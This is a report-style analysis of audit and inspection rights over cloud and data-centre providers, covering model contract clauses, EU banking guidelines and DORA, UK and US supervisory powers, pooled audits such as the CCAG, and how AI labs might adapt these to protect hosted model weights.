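> Once a year, on 60 days' written notice, the customer may ask to audit the provider's compliance with its security policies. The parties will first agree the scope, auditor and fees. The provider may satisfy the request by supplying its latest assurance report. All findings are the provider's confidential information. The provider will consider any reasonable recommendations.

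A stronger version, also invented, is longer because it settles the likely arguments in advance:

> 1. The customer may audit and inspect twice a year on ten working days' notice. If it has written reasons to suspect unauthorized access, or a regulator demands an audit, it may audit on 24 hours' notice without using up a routine audit.
> 2. The right covers the buildings in Schedule A and everything that can reach the customer's machines, including management controllers and the control plane. It also covers entry logs, camera recordings, repair tickets and interviews with staff. The provider may hide other customers' names, but must let the auditor confirm that the records are otherwise complete.
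> 3. The customer may send its own staff or any firm in Schedule B.
> 4. Within four hours of a request, the provider must preserve relevant records and equipment and suspend the site access of anyone under reasonable suspicion.
> 5. The customer may share findings in confidence with its advisers, insurers, regulators and the police, and with any company that must repair a fault.
> 6. Each side pays its own costs, but the provider pays both sides' costs if the audit finds a serious fault. The provider must repair serious faults within seven days and others within 60, and the customer may check the repairs.
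> 7. Before any landlord or subcontractor gains physical or remote access, the provider must get it to grant the customer these same rights.
> 8. If the provider refuses or delays access, the customer may withhold a fifth of the rent, seek an emergency order, and end the contract without penalty after ten days.

Suppose a subcontractor's technician enters a data hall at 2:10 on a Sunday morning to replace a failed drive in rack 14. Fifteen minutes later, a server in rack 41 restarts, though nobody at the lab requested it. The lab's security team notices at 9:00 and suspects that the technician connected a laptop to the server's management controller. The camera recordings are kept for 30 days, the longest retention period Google gives for its own data centers.

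Under the weak clause, if the lab sends its notice that morning, the earliest it can visit is 60 days later, a month after the recordings are gone. If it has already used its yearly audit, it must wait longer. The provider can also respond immediately with a SOC 2 report, but the report covers a period that ended in the spring, so it contains nothing about that Sunday. The lab has no right to question the technician, who works for another company.

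The provider's duty to report incidents may not help either. Microsoft's terms, for example, require it to notify customers only once it becomes aware of a breach. A provider with similar terms can truthfully say it knows of no breach if it hasn't investigated the restart. The lab can wipe its own software from the server, but it can't tell whether someone has altered the firmware underneath, so it must either keep using a machine it distrusts or pay to leave it idle.

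Under the strong clause, the lab gives its written reasons at nine and demands that the provider preserve the evidence. By one o'clock the provider has copied the recordings, the entry log and the management controller's log, set the server aside, and suspended the technician's badge. Because the clause flows down to subcontractors, the lab can also ask the subcontractor for the repair ticket and the laptop it issued. On Monday morning the lab's engineers arrive with a firm from Schedule B.

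The recordings show the technician opening rack 41 and plugging in a laptop, but the ticket was for rack 14. This could be theft, or a tired technician could have swapped the digits, so the auditors compare the server's firmware with a trusted copy and check the controller's log for commands sent from the laptop. They also find that the provider's rule requiring two people in the hall at night had lapsed weeks earlier. The provider has seven days to restore it, and the lab can return to check.

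The lab still may not get a complete answer. The technician may decline to speak, and a capable attacker could have erased the controller's log or used a second device that the camera didn't record. If someone copied the weights, no clause can undo that. But by Monday evening the lab knows which server to take out of service, which passwords to change and whether it has enough evidence to call the police.

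## Access rights that financial regulators require

A bank in the EU may not use a cloud for an important function unless the contract includes audit rights. If a bank wants to run its payments system on Azure, the contract must give the bank and its regulator access to Microsoft's premises, systems and records. This duty falls on the bank, but it also strengthens the bank's position in negotiations. Its negotiator can truthfully say that she cannot drop the clause, and a provider that rejects it loses such work from every bank under the same rules.

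### How the rules developed

European banking supervisors first issued common guidelines on outsourcing in 2006. In December 2017 the European Banking Authority (EBA) added final recommendations on cloud services, the draft of which had drawn the "red-line" comment. The recommendations took effect on July 1, 2018, according to Mondaq's *Time to mobilise EBA finalises guidelines on outsourcing arrangements*.

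The recommendations called for banks to obtain a written right of access to the provider's premises, devices, systems, networks and data, and an unrestricted right to inspect and audit the service. But if an audit might create a risk for another of the provider's clients, the bank and provider should agree on a different way to give the bank a similar level of assurance.

The EBA then merged the cloud recommendations into new guidelines on all outsourcing. According to Pinsent Masons, the June 2018 draft would have required an unrestricted audit right in every outsourcing contract, even for minor services. The EBA refused to exempt cloud providers, but the final guidelines of February 2019 relaxed the rule for less important functions. The guidelines applied to new contracts from September 30, 2019, and banks had until December 2021 to update old ones. The EBA also rejected requests for standard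 clauses, Pinsent Masons reported, so each bank still had to negotiate the wording itself.

Guidelines of this kind are weaker than legislation. Banks and national supervisors must make every effort to comply with them, and a supervisor that doesn't intend to comply must explain why. DORA, which has applied since January 17, 2025, is an EU regulation and binds financial firms directly.

### The rights in section 13.3 of the 2019 guidelines

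Section 13.3 of the guidelines became the model for later rules. It requires more when a bank outsources a "critical or important" function, such as payment processing. Roughly, this is a function whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, its services or its ability to meet the conditions of its license.

For a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, its supervisors, the authorities that would manage its failure, and anyone they appoint:

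- full access to relevant business premises, such as head offices and operation centers
- access to the devices, systems, networks, information and data used for the service
- access to related financial information, to staff and to the provider's external auditors
- unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the outsourcing arrangement

Access to the external auditors, which is easy to overlook, lets a bank ask the firm that wrote a SOC 2 report which sites it visited and what it left out.

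Although described as "unrestricted", the rights cover only relevant premises and the bank's own arrangement. A bank whose data is in Frankfurt has a weak claim to inspect a data center in Oregon, unless staff or systems there can access the data.

For other functions, the bank decides how much access it needs by weighing the risks, the length of the contract and the effect of an interruption. It should also consider whether the function may become critical later. For example, a bank might rent cloud servers for test data without an audit right, then want to move customer accounts onto them three years later. It would then have to ask for the right when the provider knows that leaving would be expensive.

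The guidelines also cover some of the practical terms that providers use to weaken an audit clause. A bank should give reasonable notice of a visit, except in an emergency or where notice would make the audit ineffective. The second exception allows surprise visits in principle. Auditors must have the technical skill to audit a cloud, and they must avoid or reduce risks to other clients in a shared environment.

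Under a flow-down rule, a bank should accept a subcontractor for a critical or important function only if the subcontractor grants the same access and audit rights as the main provider. Such a rule would have closed the gap in the US Environmental Protection Agency's contract.

### Limits on relying on assurance reports

The guidelines let banks use assurance reports and pooled audits, in which several customers share one audit. For critical or important functions, however, a bank should not rely on reports alone "over time." The guidelines don't give a number of years, so a bank can probably defend using only reports in the first year of a contract, but would find it harder in the sixth.

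A bank may use the reports only if it:

- is satisfied with the audit plan and with the auditor's competence
- checks that the report covers the systems and key controls that the bank has identified, and that future editions will too
- assesses each report thoroughly and confirms that it is not out of date
- confirms that the auditor followed recognized standards and tested whether the key controls worked
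- has a contractual right to ask for a wider scope, as long as its requests are reasonable
- keeps the right to carry out its own audit of a critical or important function whenever it chooses

A SOC 2 Type 1 report doesn't meet these conditions, because its auditor doesn't test whether controls worked over a period. Gaps in a report's scope are a harder problem, because the guidelines require only that the bank have a right to ask for a wider scope, and a hyperscaler is unlikely to change a shared report for one customer. If the provider refuses, the bank has to audit the missing part itself.

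The last condition is therefore the most important. A bank can use a report instead of carrying out an audit, as long as it keeps the right to audit. The hyperscalers' standard terms tend not to distinguish clearly between replacing an audit and replacing the right to one.

### What DORA requires in a contract

DORA turned much of this into law and extended it from banks and payment companies to insurers, fund managers, trading venues and most other financial firms. It governs "ICT (information and communication technology) services," which include cloud computing.

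Under Article 28, a financial firm remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations, whatever it outsources. It must keep a register of its technology contracts and decide in advance, according to risk, how often to audit a provider and what to examine. It must also be able to end a contract in certain cases, such as when the provider shows weaknesses in handling technology risk or when the arrangement prevents regulators from supervising the firm effectively.

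Article 30 requires every technology contract to cover, among other things, where the provider stores data, how it protects the data and how it will help after an incident. The provider must also cooperate with the firm's authorities. But the contract must include audit and inspection rights only if the service supports a critical or important function. The 2019 guidelines were stricter on this point, since they required banks to consider audit rights for minor functions too.

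For critical or important functions, Article 30(3)(e) gives the customer a four-part right to monitor the provider continuously. The most important part is "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the financial firm, an appointed third party and the competent authority (the firm's supervisor), according to the text reproduced in Advisera's *Article 30*. They may also copy relevant documents on site if the documents are critical to the provider's operations. Other contracts and the provider's internal policies must not impede or limit these rights in practice. For example, a provider can't grant access in the main agreement and then use a visitor policy to keep customers out of its data halls.

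The wording worried some firms. A question submitted to EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, described "unrestricted rights of access" as very troublesome and as contradicting the more detailed rules under DORA.

Article 30 partly addresses this concern with a right to agree on "alternative assurance levels" if an audit affects other clients' rights. Suppose a bank wants the complete entry log for a building it shares with 200 other customers. The provider could let an independent auditor compare the full log with the staff list and tell the bank how many entries had no valid reason, without naming the other customers. The bank would learn whether the door controls worked, though it would have to trust the auditor's count.

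Both sides must agree to the alternative, so the provider can't simply substitute a certificate for an audit. But DORA doesn't specify how seriously an audit must affect other clients before the exception applies, or what happens if the two sides can't agree. In an ordinary cloud, almost any useful record contains something about other customers, so a provider could invoke the exception for most requests. A small bank with no other cloud to move to might accept whatever the provider offered. The exception makes sense, but it also lets providers keep disputing audit access after the contract is signed.

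The remaining parts of Article 30(3)(e) require the provider to cooperate fully with on-site inspections and audits and give details of their scope, procedures and frequency. The article also requires providers to take part in financial firms' threat-led penetration tests, which imitate real attackers. Very small financial firms can agree to let an independent third party, appointed by the provider, hold the audit rights, and then ask that third party for assurance.

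Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* sets out a separate, more detailed regulation, which requires financial firms' contracts to let them obtain information, carry out inspections and audits, and test technology. A firm can use its own auditors, an appointed third party or a pooled audit. The regulation also carries over the main limits on assurance reports, including the rule against relying on them alone over time. Another regulation, adopted in 2025, requires access, inspection and audit rights to cover subcontractors that support critical or important functions.

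DORA still requires less than a carefully negotiated clause would. Article 30 doesn't require the provider to preserve evidence, admit auditors within a fixed number of hours or repair faults by a deadline. After the suspicious restart in rack 41, a bank whose contract only copied Article 30 would have a right to see the camera recordings, but no express right to stop the provider from deleting them after 30 days.

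### Which rules apply to cloud services now

DORA now governs cloud services. On September 18, 2026, the EBA published rewritten guidelines that cover other services, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026).

| Rules | Apply from | Coverage | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBA cloud recommendations | July 2018 | Banks' use of cloud services | Absorbed into the 2019 guidelines |
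| EBA outsourcing guidelines | September 2019 | Outsourcing of all kinds | DORA governs technology services; the new guidelines will replace the rest |
| DORA | January 2025 | Technology services to most financial firms | In force |
| EBA third-party risk guidelines | Date not yet set | Services other than technology | Published, not yet in effect |

The 2019 guidelines will lapse when the new ones take effect. Until then, they still matter for services such as transporting cash or storing paper records. Their Section 13.3 is no longer the right authority for a new cloud contract, although much of its content survives in DORA and the regulation on audits.

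The boundary between the two sets of rules may cause disputes. Morrison Foerster expects firms to have difficulty with services that combine technology and other work, because each firm must judge whether the technology is a large enough part of the service for DORA to apply. One example is an outside company that processes a bank's loan applications with its own software. The new guidelines give firms two years to bring existing contracts for critical or important functions into line, and also cover audit rights and subcontractors.

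### How the EU oversees providers directly

Under contractual rights, each bank examines a provider separately, and no bank can see how many others would fail at the same time. Articles 31 to 44 of DORA therefore let EU authorities examine the most important providers directly.

First, the EBA (banking), EIOPA (insurance and pensions) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (markets) jointly decide which providers to designate as critical. They start from the registers of technology contracts that financial firms keep, as National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* explains. They then consider how much damage a large failure would do, how important the affected firms are, whether those firms use the provider for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it. A provider has six weeks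 to respond before the authorities decide. A provider they have not designated can also ask for designation.

On November 18, 2025, the authorities designated 19 critical third-party providers. Insurance Journal's *Amazon, Google Named by EU Among 'Critical' Tech Providers for Finance Industry* (2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them. The designations extend well beyond cloud providers, to Bloomberg, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. They also cover Equinix and Digital Realty's European business, which run colocation data centers, so the authorities evidently count rented data center space as part of the technology that banks depend on.

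Each designated provider has a Lead Overseer, the one of the three authorities that supervises the largest share, by assets, of the firms using that provider. The Lead Overseer assesses whether the provider manages technology risk well enough and draws up a yearly plan for examining the provider. The assessment covers the physical security of premises and data centers, governance, incident reporting, testing and the provider's own audits. It concentrates on services that support financial firms' critical or important functions, so it would normally exclude a data hall reserved for an AI lab but could cover a control plane that the lab shares with banks.

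The Lead Overseer can first ask for information, including contracts, policies, security audits and incident reports. A provider may decline a simple request, but anything it supplies must not be misleading. If the Lead Overseer issues a formal decision instead, the provider must answer or face a penalty. In an investigation, officials can examine and copy records, summon the provider's representatives to explain them, and interview anyone who consents.

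During an on-site inspection, officials can enter business premises, including head offices and operation centers, and examine the systems, networks, devices and data used for the service. They can also seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires, a right that few customers could negotiate. They must give reasonable notice except in an emergency or when notice would defeat the purpose of the inspection, the same exceptions as in the 2019 guidelines.

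These powers are weaker outside the EU. The Lead Overseer can inspect a site elsewhere only if it can't get what it needs from the provider's EU subsidiary or premises, the provider consents, and the authorities of that country have been notified and don't object. A hyperscaler can therefore refuse an inspection of a data center in Virginia. The Lead Overseer must then work from the documents it has, and can take the lack of an inspection into account in its recommendations. Soon after the designations, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported concerns that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited, even though the list included some EU subsidiaries.

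After an inspection or investigation, the Lead Overseer has three months to adopt recommendations. These might concern patches, encryption or the use of a risky subcontractor. The provider then has 60 days to state that it will follow them or to explain why it won't. If the provider doesn't reply or its explanation is inadequate, the Lead Overseer publishes that fact and names the provider.

Under DORA, the Lead Overseer can impose penalty payments on a provider that withholds information, obstructs an investigation or inspection, or fails to report what it did about the recommendations. It cannot fine a provider for rejecting a recommendation. The provider first has at least 30 days to comply. The penalty can then reach 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A company with annual turnover of €100 billion averages about €274 million a day,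 so its penalty could reach €2.7 million a day and about €500 million in total, or 0.5% of annual turnover. That is a substantial sum, but a company might pay it to protect a valuable secret.

The strongest pressure on a provider comes through its customers. National supervisors inform financial firms of the risks in the recommendations, and the firms must deal with them. If a firm doesn't do enough, its supervisor can warn it that a decision may follow within 60 days. As a last resort, the supervisor can order the firm to suspend its use of the service, wholly or in part, until the provider has addressed the risks, or to end the contract.

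An order like this would be hard to use against a hyperscaler. If hundreds of banks had to leave one cloud at once, they could cause the disruption that DORA was meant to prevent. A partial suspension is more plausible. A supervisor might stop banks from using one risky service, or from placing new workloads on it. The process takes about seven months after an inspection ends, with three months for recommendations, 60 days for the provider's reply and 60 days for the warning. That may be acceptable for weak governance, but it is too slow to help a customer who suspects that someone recently broke into its servers.

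### What happened after the EU designations

By early December 2026, there was no public record of a Lead Overseer inspecting a designated provider's data center, making a finding against such a provider or imposing a penalty on one. This is weak evidence that nothing happened, because DORA doesn't require the Lead Overseer to publish routine inspections or recommendations that the provider accepts. It does require publication when a provider fails to respond properly to recommendations, and normally when a provider incurs a penalty.

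Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) describes a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, where officials discussed the oversight system. Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the current list, but officials thought that dedicated AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, indicated that AI companies had shown interest in joining the system, but there was no timetable. The article does not mention any completed inspections.

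Designation under DORA would subject a lab to inspection as a supplier to banks, but it would not give the lab a right to inspect its own host. The lab might benefit if officials also examined the companies that store its models. But officials would choose what to examine, and DORA gives the lab no right to read their findings on another company.

Supervisors have more information than before. The first annual report on incidents under DORA showed that third parties caused a third of technology failures, according to Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, which supports the case for examining suppliers. However, the figure comes from incident reports, which don't cover weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited.

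### The United Kingdom

The UK has a similar system, though it covers fewer companies and began later. The rules took effect on January 1, 2025, but no one could oversee a supplier until the Treasury designated it. The Treasury made its first designations in July 2026, naming the relevant subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Claims Journal's *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others* (2026).

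On November 17, 2026, the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine. Oversight covers only the services whose failure could harm the financial system, and the government expects the list to stay short, according to Wraight (2026) in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

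The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee these suppliers jointly. Suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. The UK regulators can demand information, commission an expert's review and order a supplier to do something or stop doing it. In serious cases they can restrict or ban its services to financial firms. An EU Lead Overseer instead makes recommendations to the supplier and relies on national supervisors to put pressure on the supplier's customers.

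The Prudential Regulation Authority expects UK banks' contracts for important outsourcing to give the bank and its regulators access, audit and information rights, much as the EBA's guidelines do. Regulators' direct oversight of suppliers adds to these duties, and banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers.

The system is too new to judge. *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (Financial News, 2026) reports that the regulators were still consulting in November 2026 on how to recover the cost of oversight, with comments due by January 19, 2027. In January 2026 they signed a memorandum with the EU authorities on cooperation over critical providers. This could spare AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg some duplicate requests, since they appear on both lists.

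### The United States

US federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) have had a more direct power for decades. Section 7(c) of the Bank Service Company Act, passed in 1962, lets them examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank to the same extent as if the bank performed them itself on its own premises. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first.

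The Act doesn't require anyone to designate the supplier first, and the regulator's power doesn't depend on the bank's contract. But the Act covers a limited range of work. Congress wrote it for companies that sorted checks, calculated interest and kept accounts, and the agencies now apply it to data processing more broadly. It fairly clearly covers a cloud service that stores a bank's account records, but a general software tool that some banks use is a harder case.

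The Act also does less for banks than DORA, because it lets regulators examine providers but gives banks no audit right. In June 2023 the three agencies issued guidance on managing suppliers that advises banks to consider audit rights in their contracts, but such guidance doesn't have the force of law. A US bank can therefore sign a cloud contract with a weak audit clause, and its regulator can still examine the provider.

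The agencies have used the power on a hyperscaler at least once. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia that April. The visit is evidence against the claim that a large cloud provider can't safely admit outsiders, though it doesn't show how much the examiners saw. The agencies can share part of a technology supplier's examination report with the banks it serves, but they don't release it to the public or to non-bank customers such as AI labs. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often examiners visit hyperscalers today or what they find.

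The regulator of federal credit unions had a temporary power to examine their technology suppliers, but it expired at the end of 2001. If a credit union and a bank use the same cloud provider, only the bank's regulator can rely on the Act to examine that provider.

### Whether anyone uses the rights

The best-documented effect of these rules is the special contract terms that hyperscalers added for banks. There is far less public evidence of a single bank using those terms to enter a hyperscaler's data center and check the work behind an assurance report. Confidentiality explains some of this lack of evidence, because banks don't normally publish audits of their suppliers and the contracts often forbid it.

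There are also good reasons to think that individual audits are uncommon. Small banks often lack the expertise, and reading and filing the latest SOC 2 report is easier for any bank. A bank that audits alone also pays the whole cost of work that benefits every customer of the same cloud. It may be reluctant to find a serious fault, because it would then have to manage the risk, explain itself to its supervisor and perhaps prepare to leave the provider, which could cost far more than the audit.

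The rules counter this by requiring banks to plan their audits and forbidding permanent reliance on reports. Supervisors can ask to see the plan and the results, but whether this works depends on how closely they look, because a bank can produce a respectable audit file without anyone visiting the provider. Pooled audits address the problems of cost and expertise better, because many small customers can pay for one skilled team together.

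An access right has some value even if it goes unused. A bank that suspects an intrusion doesn't first have to negotiate permission to investigate, and a provider that could be audited has a reason to keep its records in order. That incentive weakens if the provider learns over the years that no auditors come. Regulators have done well at getting access rights into contracts, but they have not yet published enough to show that anyone regularly uses them to check hyperscalers' security.

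## Audits shared by many customers

In a pooled audit, customers examine the provider together or hire someone to do it for all of them. The best-known organizer is the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG), an association of European financial firms whose members audit AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Its audits are the best public evidence that hyperscalers will show their security records to auditors their customers choose.

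### How the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group began

Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, wanted to move regulated work to American hyperscalers. Christian Tuffers, who co-founded its cloud team, recalled in a talk transcribed in HashiCorp's *Agile with compliance* that the company's regulators were skeptical but supportive. They insisted that the company stay in control of its suppliers, which meant obtaining an unrestricted audit right and using it.

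Tuffers said that when Deutsche Börse asked a hyperscaler for a full audit, the request was "not compatible with their culture." Deutsche Börse was also too small to audit a company the size of AWS or Microsoft without help. After workshops with the providers and the regulator, it founded a group of German financial institutions to share the work, and Dutch, Italian and Spanish banks joined later.

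The group started in June 2017 and ran a pilot audit of AWS later that year, according to *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG)*, a presentation by two Deutsche Börse managers (Girg and Bahnemann, 2018). In the pilot, "crew members" did the fieldwork, while "passengers" only helped plan it. For its next audit, of Microsoft Azure in 2018, the group dropped the passenger role and required every participating institution to supply at least one auditor and one legal contact, and to pay its own costs. This kept out firms that wanted the results without doing any of the work.

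AWS said in January 2024 that the group had more than 50 member institutions. In July 2025 it described the group as a not-for-profit association that was still growing. Only some members take part in any one audit.

### Preparing an audit

To join a shared audit, each institution must already have an audit right in its own contract with the provider. The group's coordinator sends the provider a list of participants, and the provider confirms that each has the right. The provider then waives part of its confidentiality agreements, because otherwise the participants' auditors could not discuss the provider's security with each other. The participants also sign an agreement among themselves for that audit, covering its scope and how many staff each will contribute.

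The group and the provider agree on a rough scope and dates. The participants then decide which risks are most serious and write a detailed plan. They concentrate on what the provider controls, including the data center compound, hardware, platform and staff. The customers' settings are outside the scope. After the 2022 audit, AWS reminded customers that their own auditors would still have to check the environments that customers build on its services.

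Auditors acting for many banks need a common list, because each bank would otherwise ask the same question in its own way. They use the Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalog of security controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit organization. Version 4 divides cloud security into 17 domains, and the Alliance has published auditing guidelines for each one.

One bank may want to know whether an AWS engineer could read its payment records, while another asks who can log in to the machines that run its loan system. Both questions belong under identity and access management, so an auditor can answer them together by reading AWS's access policy, obtaining the list of staff with special privileges and checking a sample of approvals. Another team can examine encryption at the same time. Tuffers said that a full audit is possible because the members divide the domains among themselves.

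The matrix covers cloud services in general, so banks have tried to adapt it. ECUC, a coalition of European financial institutions that use the cloud, set up a team to write a financial services addendum with the Cloud Security Alliance. Banks could then use the addendum as an audit standard.

The 2023 audit included access management, change control, logging and encryption. It covered particular services, such as virtual server rental, in the regions the participants use, such as Frankfurt. AWS gave the auditors online training and held briefings in Paris, Barcelona and London. Bank auditors probably need this, since few of them know a hyperscaler's systems from the inside, but it also means that the company under audit teaches its auditors where to look.

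### Fieldwork, remote and on site

The amount of travel has varied a great deal:

| Audit | Where the auditors worked | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2020 | Entirely remote | About six months |
| AWS, 2022 | Remote, and in Seattle, Dublin and Frankfurt | February to December |
| AWS, 2023 | Remote, and in Arlington, Virginia | Not published |
| AWS, 2024 | Entirely on site, at one or more locations in Europe and North America (two in all) | February to December |

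The group audited Google remotely because of the pandemic. *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021) describes how auditors from the group, which then had 39 members, examined evidence in shared online folders and interviewed Google's specialists by video. Christina Hepp, an audit manager at Commerzbank, said the auditors checked documents and samples and that Google gave them extensive insight into its live systems.

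An auditor can do much of the work remotely. To check whether former employees still have access, the auditor needs the personnel list and the access list, and can watch over a shared screen while an engineer runs the query. But remote work is a poor way to find an unlocked side door, because the provider's staff hold the camera and choose what it shows.

The on-site audits may not have included a visit inside a data center. Girg and Bahnemann's plan for the group's audits included inspections of data centers and operations centers. AWS's public accounts mention no visit to a data hall, and the only building they name is the company's second headquarters, in Arlington. The auditors may have entered AWS's data centers in Dublin or Frankfurt, but they may equally have sat in a meeting room reading records too sensitive to put online.

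German supervisors' attitude to certificates may help to explain this. Deutsche Bundesbank's *Protokoll Sonderfachgremium Cloud zum Thema „Zertifikate“ am 07.10.2021* (2021) records a meeting between supervisors and banks. The participants agreed that certificates and their audit reports could be enough on their own for simple matters, such as a data center's fire suppression system. A bank that takes this view will have its auditors examine access rights and encryption instead. A lab that fears someone will steal a server from the building has more reason to inspect physical security.

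### Findings and follow-up

After the fieldwork, the auditors write down their observations, and the provider checks the facts before the auditors finish the report. Every participant can see the detailed plans, evidence and reports, and decides for itself how serious each observation is.

Suppose the auditors find that the provider takes five days to cancel contractors' access after they leave. A bank that uses the cloud only for test data might accept the delay, but one that runs payments there might demand a one-day limit or encrypt its data with keys the contractors can't reach. At the 2021 meeting, participants agreed that if a bank can't get enough information about a control, it must assess the risk and then reduce it, accept it or limit its use of the cloud.

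Members can follow up on the findings separately or as a group. At Deutsche Börse, the findings go to Tuffers' own team, which has to "chase the cloud service providers" until they fix the problems. This passing remark is more informative than the official announcements because it confirms that the audits find real faults and that providers don't always fix them without being pushed.

AWS had begun the 2025 CCAG audit by July 2025. A year later, the newest CCAG announcement on AWS's security blog was still about the 2024 audit. The lack of a newer announcement doesn't mean the 2025 audit failed, because AWS took about seven months to announce the end of the 2024 audit.

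### Pools that hire an outside firm

The CCAG decided in 2018 not to hire one audit firm for the whole group. Each member may bring in outside auditors, who work under that member's direction. Other pools have chosen to hire a single firm for all their members.

In March 2026 AWS announced that 36 German insurers, which together collect more than 63% of the country's insurance premiums, had completed their second joint audit of the company. A single security firm, DCSO, did the work remotely for them. It used the C5 criteria, a catalog of cloud security requirements from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. The insurers considered the audit efficient but said planning and coordination had taken substantial effort. For the first time, two of the insurers' representatives sat in on the interviews, which suggests they wanted to see more of the work for themselves.

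London has a similar group, the Cloud Pooled Audit Group. The Worshipful Company of Information Technologists (WCIT), a professional and charitable body in the City of London, began developing it with the accounting firm Grant Thornton in 2019. In January 2025, WCIT (2025) announced that the group had completed its first audit, for a number of UK and global banks, and was preparing more with a larger membership. WCIT did not name the banks or the provider, and it published no findings. The announcement shows that the method can work under UK rules, though the organizers took about five years to get from the idea to a finished audit.

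Hiring a firm saves each customer from having to find its own skilled auditors. But the customers learn less about the provider, and they depend on the quality of one firm's work. If the firm misjudges a control, all 36 insurers receive the same mistaken finding. The CCAG's members can look at the evidence themselves and dispute a finding they think is wrong.

### When a bank may rely on a pooled audit

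Pinsent Masons' *EBA provides criteria for 'pooled audits' in CEBS update* describes the conditions for pooled audits in the EBA's June 2018 draft guidelines. These conditions were almost the same as those the final guidelines set for assurance reports. In particular, the audit had to cover the key systems the bank had identified, and the bank had to keep the right to carry out its own audit.

DORA is less strict about pooled audits. The regulation, as reproduced by Advisera, sets such conditions for certificates and for reports that the provider supplies, but requires only that a pooled audit be "appropriate." The distinction makes sense, because in a pooled audit the customers choose the questions and the auditors. Under the regulation, customers may do the audit themselves or appoint a firm to do it. They may also jointly test the provider's technology, including through simulated attacks.

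The old conditions are still a good checklist. For instance, a bank whose data is in Ireland gets little from an audit of systems in Frankfurt. Under both sets of rules, a bank keeps its legal responsibility when it joins a pool, so it can't excuse a weakness to its supervisor by saying the pool overlooked it.

### What 40 members save

Girg and Bahnemann used a simple model to explain the savings. They assumed that a separate audit takes the provider 100 units of effort, of which 80 are the same for every customer and 20 are specific to one. Two separate audits therefore take 200 units, while a joint audit for both customers takes 120 because the provider does the common part only once.

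This example applies the same split to 40 members, using invented prices. A separate audit costs the customer €500,000 and uses €250,000 of the provider's staff time. The members divide the common part equally, and joining costs each of them €15,000 in legal work, travel and meetings.

| Cost | 40 separate audits | One pooled audit |
|---|---|---|
| Each member | €500,000 | €125,000 |
| All 40 members | €20 million | €5 million |
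| Provider | €10 million | €2.2 million |

Each member's €125,000 consists of €10,000 for the common part, €100,000 for its own questions and €15,000 for joining. Doubling the membership to 80 would halve each member's share of the common part, saving it only €5,000. The saving depends far more on how similar the members' needs are. If half of the audit, instead of a fifth, were specific to each customer, each member would pay about €271,000, and the saving would fall from 75% to 46%.

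This explains why the group works so hard to agree on a common scope and leaves out the customers' own settings. It also gives members a financial reason to drop questions that no other member is asking.

The comparison overstates the savings from the pooled audit, because many of the 40 members would never have paid for a separate audit and so don't save €375,000. The pool lets them take part in an audit they would otherwise have skipped, which is arguably the greater benefit.

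### What outsiders can't check

Most of the public evidence comes from the companies under audit. AWS and Google wrote the accounts of their own audits and chose which of the auditors' remarks to quote, nearly all of them compliments. In 2022 the auditors thanked AWS's security assurance team for "exercising constant pressure for the timely delivery of information." AWS presented this as praise, but it suggests that other parts of the company were slow to hand over evidence.

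Only the participants and their regulators may read the results of the AWS audits. Even within the CCAG, the general membership agreement lets institutions discuss methods but not what they have found at a particular provider. Outsiders can't tell how many flaws the auditors found, how serious they were or how long the repairs took. Secrecy is reasonable until a flaw is fixed, but harder to justify for summary figures that would help customers without helping attackers, such as the number of serious findings and the share that the provider fixed within a year.

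A shared scope also leaves gaps, because the provider helps outline it and the members' most common concerns come first. Even an audit that lasts most of a year covers only selected services. A bank that depends on an unusual service may contribute an auditor for months and learn little about the system that concerns it most. It can audit that system separately, but it must then pay the full cost.

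Nine years after the CCAG began, pooled audits have still not stopped banks from repeating each other's work. *Common Cloud Controls* (2026), from the open-source finance group FINOS, says that banks and insurers still rebuild almost identical security reviews and audit evidence. It proposes a common set of control descriptions that each institution can adapt. *New standard-setting body created to streamline how financial institutions assess third-party technology* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that the Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council, whose membership is voluntary, started work in November 2026 on making financial firms' assessments of technology suppliers more uniform.

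### What AI labs would need to copy the model

AI labs don't appear to have tried a pooled audit, and saving money is not a strong reason for them to start. Under the same assumptions as before, three labs would each pay about €248,000 instead of €500,000, a negligible difference for a company that pays billions in rent.

AI labs have good reasons to pool their audits. Few people can audit the firmware of AI servers or a hyperscaler's control plane, so labs that each look for their own team may compete for the same experts. Pooling also answers the providers' objection that individual audits of shared systems would expose other customers. If several of the largest customers appoint one firm to examine the control plane, the provider has to give access only once, to people it has had time to vet.

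Pooled audits suit some layers better than others. Labs that rent from the same hyperscaler probably share its control plane, its rules for staff access and its process for updating firmware, but they may not share a building. A pool could therefore examine the common systems while each lab inspected its own dedicated site. In the cost model, the common part would be large for the control plane and close to zero for site guards.

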